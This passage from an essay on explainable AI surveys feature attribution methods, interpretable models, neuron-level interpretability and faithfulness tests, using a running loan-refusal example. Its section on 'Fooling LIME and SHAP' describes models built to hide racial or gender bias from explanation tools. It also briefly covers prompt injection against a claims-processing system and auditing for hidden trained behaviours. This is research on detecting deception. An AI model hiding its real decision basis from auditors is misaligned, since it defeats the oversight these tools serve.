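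The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the defendants' data, which had seven. Neural networks produced similar or greater disagreement compared with a simpler linear-type model. LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about photographs, however, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

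In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces much of it to choices that users seldom see, such as the baseline, the path to it, and what it means for a feature to be absent. In the example of the two loan limits, each method correctly computes its own quantity, but a chart headed "most important factors" does not show which computation produced it.

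Some of the disagreement is noise, however. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. In that study, grouping a numerical feature such as age into bands seemed to change LIME's explanations less than SHAP's, but LIME's noise may have hidden the effect.

Changing the model can also change the explanation, even when the decisions stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that different types of model with equivalent predictions could receive different SHAP attributions, even after the researchers controlled for chance differences in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. If two such features matter equally, for every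 model in which one ranks higher there is an equally good model in which the other does. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the ranking to learn why people fail to repay loans, but it need not matter to an applicant who wants to know about the one network that rejected their application.

### Explanations that hide what a model does

A lender may have reasons to prefer a misleading explanation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built three classifiers that judged real cases purely by race or gender. One predicted reoffending, one violent crime and one credit risk. The researchers report that LIME and SHAP gave innocuous explanations, and that neither method flagged race or gender as important for any of the test cases.

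Slack and colleagues designed these models to deceive, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models escape detection by accident. But when the company under inspection built the model, a regulator cannot treat a LIME or SHAP chart that shows no bias as proof of fairness. The regulator would do better to compare the model's decisions, such as whether otherwise similar men and women receive the same result.

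Since equally accurate models can have different explanations, a company could also train many models without manipulating any of them, then keep the one whose explanation chart suits it best. *ICML 2025* (2025), a notice from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), recommends documenting the models the developers considered and showing how explanations vary across all valid models, which would make an unusual choice stand out. Both measures depend on the company's honesty about which models it tried.

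### The impossibility theorem

Even an exact attribution, honestly reported, may not answer the question people use it for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

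Suppose a network uses only income, and its output for this applicant is 1 above the average. Completeness then forces income's attribution to be 1, whether the network's output rises or falls with income at that point. A higher income would help the applicant in the first case and harm them in the second.

The theorem extends this to any number of features. It concerns an inspector who uses the attribution alone to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near this applicant. Whatever rule the inspector uses, its lowest success rate on any model whose output rises and its lowest on any model whose output falls add up to at most 100%, the same total as tossing a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output depends on the feature at all near this applicant. A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the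 output, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a suitable pattern of straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size generally are. Changing the model far from the applicant, while keeping its behaviour nearby fixed, can then give the attribution any value.

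This result concerns guarantees, so attributions could still work well for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

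The theorem does not apply to system A, which is linear and whose features can only be 0 or 1. It also does not cover LIME, plain gradients or counterfactuals, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Most importantly, it does not rule out querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output can never change faster than its inputs, and an inspector wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

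Later work has extended the negative results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and avoids it by giving attributions to groups of features instead of single ones. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases for someone who already knows the decision and the general type of model. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A counterfactual from a typical search is still true of the one imaginary applicant it describes, but it gives no sound basis for predictions about anyone else.

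The same methods become informative when the recipient also knows that the model is simple or smooth, for example that a tree is shallow or that a network's output cannot change abruptly. The second lender could make its chart more useful by publishing a proven limit on how fast system B's output can change. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple, and prove one version of this for tabular data.

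### Why an explanation does not show that a decision was wrong

The refused applicant may accept that system B relied on their debt and still believe that they would have repaid the loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes people who contest a decision, and need evidence that it was wrong, from people who seek recourse, who accept the decision and want to know what to change.

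A counterfactual might show the applicant that someone almost identical would get the loan. The applicant might object that the model should treat such similar people alike. If that is right, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the imaginary approval and not the real refusal. LIME has a similar limitation. It might show that requesting a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which is suspicious, but the error could again be in the decision about a similar applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when such an explanation conflicts with a correct human intuition, the conflict only establishes that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases. They prove the same for anchors, which are rules such as "high debt and under 25" that nearly always lead to the same decision among those cases. Since most models make errors somewhere, such a conflict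 is a weak reason to overturn a refusal.

They identify three stronger kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks that differ only in arbitrary choices such as random starting weights, and 30 approve the applicant. Then 70 networks are wrong if the applicant's data warrant approval, and 30 are wrong if the data warrant refusal. A network picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person, provided the data are accurate.

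The applicant can also show that the data are inaccurate and that the correct data would lead to approval. They may also have relevant evidence that is not among the model's inputs, as when a student accused of cheating produces earlier drafts of an essay. LIME and SHAP charts provide none of this evidence. The lender would have to run additional models, disclose the data it used, let the applicant try corrected values, or have a person review the new documents.

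### Which uses survive

Post-hoc methods are easiest to justify in debugging, where a misleading explanation wastes some of an engineer's time and a good one can reveal a fault that doesn't show in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier would have been useless elsewhere.

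Researchers in Berlin found a similar fault in a classifier that recognised horses. According to the research institute BIFOLD, about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, and an attribution method highlighted it. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Using the attribution only to choose what to test avoids most of the criticisms, because the proof comes from changing the pictures.

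Explanations produced after a decision can suggest faults that a model doesn't have and miss faults that it does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives counterexamples with suppressor variables, which have no connection to the outcome but help a model cancel noise in other features. An engineer who sees such a feature highlighted may wrongly conclude that the model has learned a false association. An explanation that shows no fault doesn't prove that the model is sound, since methods can miss faults that nobody thought to look for. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial data and found that none was best in every setting, which is a reason to test a method on the kind of model in question before relying on it.

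Another advantage is that these methods work on models already in use, so a hospital or bank can apply them without replacing anything. Rudin argues that for serious decisions it should replace the model with one that people can read. Until it does, its staff have to work with the model they have. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can help those staff without reproducing the model's reasoning. They cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant areas of the X-ray than when it gave only its output. With the highlighting, the radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made human-AI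 teams perform worse or encouraged people to defer to the machine. A hospital therefore needs to test the explanations with its own staff. A good result would justify using them as an aid but would not show that they are faithful to the model's reasoning.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares the explanations to idealised models in science, which are strictly false but useful as long as the user knows where they depart from the truth. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows roughly how much difference it makes. The second lender doesn't know how far its chart departs from the network unless it has tested one against the other. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that even a faithful explanation shows researchers only what a model relies on, not whether nature works in the same way.

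Explanations produced after the decision are most reliable when they answer a question narrow enough to check by running the model. The second lender can rerun system B with the applicant's debt removed and everything else unchanged. If the network approves, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that removing the debt would have reversed the decision, and the theorems about attributions don't cast doubt on that statement. The applicant then knows which entry in the credit register to check first. If the debt belongs to somebody else, the rerun is grounds for reversing the refusal. If the debt is real, the applicant can start paying it off, but the result holds only for this version of the network, which the lender may have replaced by the time the debt is paid.

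## Models whose reasoning can be read directly

The first lender doesn't need an attached tool, because the applicant reads the same formula that computes the refusal. A model is inherently interpretable when people can directly read the computation that produces its decisions. An explanation copied from system A's formula is always consistent with the model.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, break this idea into five conditions. The parts of the model that the explanation mentions must help to compute the output. The explanation must correctly predict the effect of changing those parts. The changes must resemble situations from the model's training, since its output on bizarre inputs shows little about how it normally works. People's descriptions of the parts must be accurate. Finally, the described parts must account for a stated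 share of the output, and the explanation must report the remainder. System A meets all five conditions as long as "high debt" means what a reader would take it to mean.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

People wrote scorecards by hand long before machine learning. Rudin mentions the 1928 Burgess model, which predicted a higher chance of parole violation if a prisoner was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A readable model can still be bad, but anyone who read this one could see which factors were objectionable.

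Algorithms can now choose the points in a scorecard. One called RiskSLIM produced a five-line scorecard that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. For example, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. The predicted risk is 11.9% for a total of -1 and 95.3% for a total of 4.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits determines the decision. The CORELS algorithm learned one from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

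(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ·(number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. This kind of search is very hard in general, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute, with the help of theorems that let it skip most of the candidates.

Short lists and scorecards treat numbers crudely, since debt is either high or not. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

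z = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each function f depends on only one feature. Training determines the shape of each function's curve. The curve for debt might stay flat up to £5,000, fall steeply until £20,000 and then level off. A person can work out an applicant's score by reading one height off each curve and adding the heights to β₀. In the general form, the left side of the equation is g(E[y]), a fixed function of the expected outcome. For loans, it is the same z that system A converts into a probability.

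A plain additive model cannot express that debt matters less for people with high incomes. Developers can add a function of both features, but its graph is a surface, and each added pair gives people more to read. Even without pairs, a model can have too many curves to understand together. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, so someone could study 200 curves one at a time and still not grasp how they combine.

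### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

These models need inputs that already mean something. "Debt" does, but a single pixel in a scanned payslip doesn't. A concept bottleneck model deals with such inputs in two stages:

x → c → y

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network converts the raw input x into scores c for concepts that people have named, and a second part, often as simple as a scorecard, computes the decision y from those scores. The developers choose the concepts beforehand and train one unit of the network to represent each. They need training examples labelled with both the concepts and the right decisions, and the training reduces errors in both. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, contrasts this approach with methods that search a network that has already been trained for patterns that correspond to a concept.

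Suppose the second lender builds a model like this to read payslips and bank statements. The model gives the applicant 0.9 for stable income, 0.1 for clean credit history and 0.8 for high debt, then applies system A's weights. The result is z = -1 + 1.35 + 0.1 - 1.6 = -1.15, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant can dispute any of the three scores and work out what a correction would change, but cannot see how the network got 0.8 from the bank statements.

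The explanation also depends on the list of concepts. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) warns that poorly defined or missing concepts can make interpretations incomplete or skewed.

A more serious problem is leakage, in which a concept's score encodes information beyond what its name describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. If postcodes help predict repayment, training can cause the lender's network to encode the postcode in the income score, because that reduces error in the final decisions.

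Suppose two applicants have equally secure jobs, and neither has high debt or a clean credit history. The network gives one a score of 0.95 for stable income and the other, who is from a poorer district, 0.60. The first gets z = -1 + 1.5·0.95 = 0.425 and a loan. The second gets z = -1 + 1.5·0.60 = -0.1 and a refusal. The second applicant would conclude that the lender doubts that their job is secure, even though the sum is correct and accurately predicts what a higher score would do. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove this difference, but a larger shift could still push someone's score below 0.5, so that it rounds to 0. The lender could look for leakage by having people rate the same payslips and comparing their ratings with the network's in each district.

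### A language model that translates and a logic engine that decides

Some decisions depend on long rules with many exceptions, which a sum of concept scores cannot represent well. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network handles the language or images, and a program makes the decision by following explicit rules. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) describes a system that decides whether an insurance policy covers a claim.

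A large language model first translates the 20-to-50-page policy into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. It does this once per policy, and experts can correct the translation. A smaller language model then extracts the facts from each claim, turning "Alice is the sister of Bob" into is_sister(ALICE, BOB). Finally, a theorem prover assumes that Alice is not covered and looks for a contradiction with the rules and facts. If it finds one, she is covered, and the prover lists a minimal set of rules and facts that leads to the contradiction. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, a situation where every rule and fact holds but she is not covered. As with MYCIN, the user reads the same rules that the program applied.

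Peer and Stabinger compared ATA, which uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract facts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding the claims alone. The percentages of correct decisions were as follows.

| System | Travel (130 claims) | Electronics (240 claims) | Dental (230 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, without reasoning | 51.0 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| Language model alone, with reasoning | 65.9 | 73.1 | 91.5 |
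| ATA | 72.9 | 74.0 | 88.6 |

They then checked the translated travel policy against the original, without looking at the test claims, added missing clauses and terms, and clarified vague definitions. ATA's accuracy on the travel claims rose to 87.2%, compared with 76.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four language models deciding alone. ATA also gave identical results when run repeatedly on the same claims. But the claims are not public, the system's developers made the corrections, and language models have improved considerably since 2025.

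Even the repaired system was wrong about one travel claim in eight, and it supplied a formally correct proof or counterexample for those decisions too. Peer and Stabinger describe ATA as immune to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the language model in the text of a claim. They argue that an attacker could at worst alter the facts that reach the prover, but altering those facts may be enough for a fraudulent claimant. They also warn that the language model may be biased when it extracts the facts.

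### A readable formula with an unreadable input

The same weakness appears if the third lender rebuilds system C so that the language model only fills in three facts from the application and system A's formula makes the decision. Suppose the applicant's only debt is a loan they guaranteed for a brother, who is repaying it on time. The language model has to classify this as high debt (1) or not (0), and the lender refuses the application if the entry is 1 and approves it otherwise.

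The formula fully explains why high debt leads to a refusal, but the decision depended on whether a guarantee counts as debt, and the language model determined that by a process nobody can read. The model might count guarantees as debt more often for applicants from certain postcodes, and the formula would not reveal this because it contains no postcode. The EU Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, and that procedure arguably includes a step like this one.

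The rebuilt system is still easier to challenge than the original system C. The applicant sees three definite claims about themselves instead of a persuasive paragraph, and can contest any that are wrong. An inspector can submit the same application with different postcodes and check whether the three facts change. These checks are practical because the language model fills in only three facts, whereas if it filled in 300, few applicants would find the one that mattered.

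### Must explanations of opaque models be wrong?

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, and because a model rarely has to be opaque to be accurate on structured data (tables of features that each have a natural meaning, such as income or age). *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

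The argument for the first premise is that if an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which ones. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may rely on different factors. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with factors such as age and criminal history.

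This reasoning applies only to explanations that imitate a whole model. Other statements about an opaque model can be correct, such as a counterfactual that the lender has checked by rerunning the network. An incomplete explanation can also be true, though it may be useless. Rudin gives an example in which heat maps show the image areas that a network used as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same, so they cannot explain why the network chose one label over the other.

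Rudin's premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version supports much of the same conclusion. A short explanation of an opaque model has to leave out most of the model, and readers usually cannot tell whether what was left out matters.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

For the second premise, Rudin compares COMPAS with the three-rule CORELS list. On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms, although the list uses only age, prior offences and sex, far fewer factors than COMPAS. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque models, since COMPAS is probably closed rather than opaque. Rudin also reports that standard machine learning methods were about as accurate as interpretable ones at predicting reoffending, which is more relevant. But that may be because nobody can predict reoffending very well from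 such records, in which case a complex model could do little better than a simple one.

Rudin's other main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The project's analysts achieved larger gains by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them, so interpretability improved accuracy. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations lack analysts who can do this, and that interpretable models can take considerable effort and computing to build.

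Readable models are harder to build for images and language. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) notes that concept bottleneck models for images often perform worse than opaque ones. It uses descriptive sentences about each category, written by the language model GPT-3, as concepts, and reports accuracy similar to or better than that of opaque models. But another neural network, CLIP, scores how well an image fits each sentence, so the first stage is still opaque. For language, scorecards and rule lists cannot hold a conversation or write a program. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) found its models competitive at classifying text, and describes generating text as more challenging.

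The evidence for Rudin's premise is strongest for tables of meaningful features, the kind of data Rudin applies it to. System B's several hundred numbers are such a table, so the second lender should at least train a scorecard and an additive model on the same data and compare them. Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a milder alternative, Rudin proposes requiring organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

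If the additive model is as accurate as system B, the lender has little reason to keep the network except to protect a trade secret. If system B gets two more decisions in every hundred right, replacing it would lead to 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants. Rudin's argument does not settle whether readable reasons are worth the extra mistakes. That depends partly on whether people use the reasons to catch errors. Rudin points out that a judge who could read COMPAS would see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and could allow for that. But in experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's weights were at first worse at correcting its mistakes.

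### Neural networks built to be readable

If language tasks require neural networks, developers can try to make the networks themselves easier to read. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before the output. They first built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and an automatic annotator to label the training text with them. The score that the model gives each candidate for the next piece of text is an exact sum:

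ℓ = Σ φ_c + ρ

where φ_c is the contribution of concept c and ρ is whatever the concepts do not account for. Training also hid random words from the model, so an inspector can remove a word from the input without creating a situation the model never met.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. In smaller test models, the loss in performance from adding concepts did not grow with scale. This is strong evidence that a language model can have a readable last step without performing much worse. But the concept module contains only 4% of the parameters, and most of the other parameters help determine which concepts are active. If Steerling-8B refused a loan, an inspector could see how much "late payments" contributed to the word "refuse", but not why that concept was active or whether it also encoded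 the applicant's postcode. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

OpenAI researchers tried to make the inside of the network readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) Each unit then has only a few connections, which a person can follow.

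The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the text.

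Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much better evidence for an explanation than plausibility alone.

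Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they chose tasks that looked simple. One of these, choosing a quotation mark, is far simpler than weighing a loan application. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining individual weights in such models have a function people can describe, which is not true of ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way.

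### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Such special designs would matter less if people could read ordinary networks. For years most researchers thought this was impossible, because single units, or neurons, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view was mostly mistaken. Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and estimated that about 90% of these outputs have one main job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to neurons whose job expands during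 training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the researcher includes, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given only a written description of a neuron, another AI model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong responses with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

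*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggests that neurons had looked so confusing because researchers needed to examine what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron responds to questions about password-cracking software and about the Gospels. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

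Reading one neuron is still very different from reading a decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) so that its prediction error rises by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. To inspect a 300-token refusal from the largest model, someone would have to consider about 86 million neuron activations and work out how they combined.

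Neurons are also only one part of a language model. Other components move information between words, and every layer adds its results to a shared running total. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little overlap between features in the neurons but thinks many features still share the same space in the running total.

Readable neurons can be useful before anyone can read a whole decision. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that such neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. An auditor with access to system C's weights could look for neurons that respond to the names of particular districts, switch them off and run the application again. If the refusal became an approval, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the applicant's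 address had contributed to the refusal, even if the written reasons mentioned only late payments.

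## What makes an explanation faithful, and how this is tested

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what caused the decision. If system C refused the applicant because of their address, a paragraph that blames late payments is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

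Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a text generator trained to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations written by people. The generator gets better at sounding like a person giving reasons, but nothing in its training connects those reasons to how the model makes its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge who reads one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may believe it describes how the model reached that prediction.

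### Accuracy and completeness

Accuracy concerns whether a decision was right. If the refused applicant would have repaid the loan, system A made a mistake, but "high debt ruled you out" is still a faithful explanation of that mistake.

Completeness has two meanings. In ordinary use, an explanation is complete if it leaves nothing out. For example, "High debt counted against you" is faithful but incomplete if credit history also affected the decision. For feature attributions, completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this property among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, but notes that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially.

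Wrong attributions can also pass a test that checks only their total. For system A, SHAP gave +0.75 for stable income, -0.5 for credit history and -1.0 for debt. Swapping the figures for income and debt would leave the total at -0.75, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that their stable income had counted against them.

### Why human approval cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare others against. Annotators who highlight the words that support a verdict record their own reasons, which the model may not share. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that recognised messages about atheism by header words such as "Posting". A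 faithful explanation has to highlight "Posting", but annotators who had marked the sentences about religion would count that as an error.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model when the highlights looked sensible, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

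Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that supposedly need no separate explanation. Studies have cast doubt on some researchers' view that attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each word, directly show the model's reasoning.

### A matter of degree

An explanation simplifies the reasoning it describes, so for some inputs the two will diverge. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method, and by 2020 many papers had done so. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. They would rather know whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or group of inputs. (Their argument does not apply to system A's formula, which leaves nothing out, but it does apply to any explanation much shorter than the model.)

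Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness allows for degrees. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered. The second lender might claim, for example, that its chart predicts the effect of changing any one of ten named inputs to within 0.05. An inspector could test that claim, but could not test a claim that the chart is simply "faithful".

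### Deleting what the explanation names

If high debt drove a refusal, taking the debt away should make the model less inclined to refuse. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned this idea into two measures:

comprehensiveness = m(x) - m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) - m(r alone)

Here x is the input, r is the part of the input the explanation names, and m is the probability the model gives to its original decision. High comprehensiveness means the model became much less confident without r. For sufficiency, lower is better, since a value near or below zero means r alone kept the model as confident as before.

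An attribution method scores every word instead of naming a few, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1% of words, then the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the drops in probability. A deletion curve plots the model's output after each step, and should fall steeply if the method has found what the model relied on. An insertion curve plots the output as features are restored to an empty input, starting with the top-ranked ones.

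The early results showed that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge widely. In one task, a network read reports of clinical trials and decided whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. The attention weights matched the passages that annotators had marked far better than a random ranking did (0.51 against 0.01, where 1 is perfect). Yet deleting the top-ranked words barely changed the network's confidence, perhaps partly because the network was poor at the task. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on the other six datasets.

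Researchers still use these tests. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) hid parts of 30 sales histories in order of attributed importance, and the forecasts got worse much faster than when it hid parts at random. Beating a random order is a low standard, however, because a method can do so and still miss much of what the model uses.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024; final version 2025) compares explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Single words were the most comprehensive form in 7 of 12 comparisons, while phrase pairs were the most sufficient in 7 of 12, so these two measures of faithfulness favoured different forms. Phrase pairs also agreed better with human annotations than single words did, so people would probably find them more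 plausible, although they were less comprehensive. The models tested, BERT and BART, are small and old by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for today's language models.

### Measures that disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other even when the rule is known. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debt or a recent default, and an applicant has both. The explanation "high debt" has perfect sufficiency, because high debt alone leads to a refusal, but zero comprehensiveness, because the default still leads to a refusal when the debt is removed.

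Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight measures into a common notation and sort them by what they take an explanation to claim. Some test whether the decision depended on the named features, and others whether those features were enough for it. A third group tests whether the attribution scores predict how the output changes. One of these, infidelity, is the average of

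(φ·I - [s(x) - s(x - I)])²

where φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input and s is the model's score for its decision. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that faithfulness requires an explanation to make a true claim about the model's behaviour, but does not determine which claim. That depends on what people use the explanation for.

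A method can also pass part of a test and fail the rest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores with the effects of altering 116 internal features of a language model. In the linear version of the test, the scores had a modest correlation with the size of the effects (0.26) and practically none with their direction (-0.05). This fits the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that such attributions cannot guarantee even the direction of an effect. *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single measure is neutral between families of attribution methods, and therefore reports several.

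### What counts as removing the debt?

A researcher can delete a word from a text, but system A needs a value for every fact, so removing high debt from the calculation requires choosing a value to replace it. System A's score for refusal is 1 minus the probability of repayment, which is 0.82 for this applicant.

| Value used for high debt | z | Score for refusal | Drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
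| 1 (the applicant's own) | -1.5 | 0.82 | | Refuse |
| 0 (none) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | Approve |
| 0.5 (the average) | -0.5 | 0.62 | 0.20 | Refuse |

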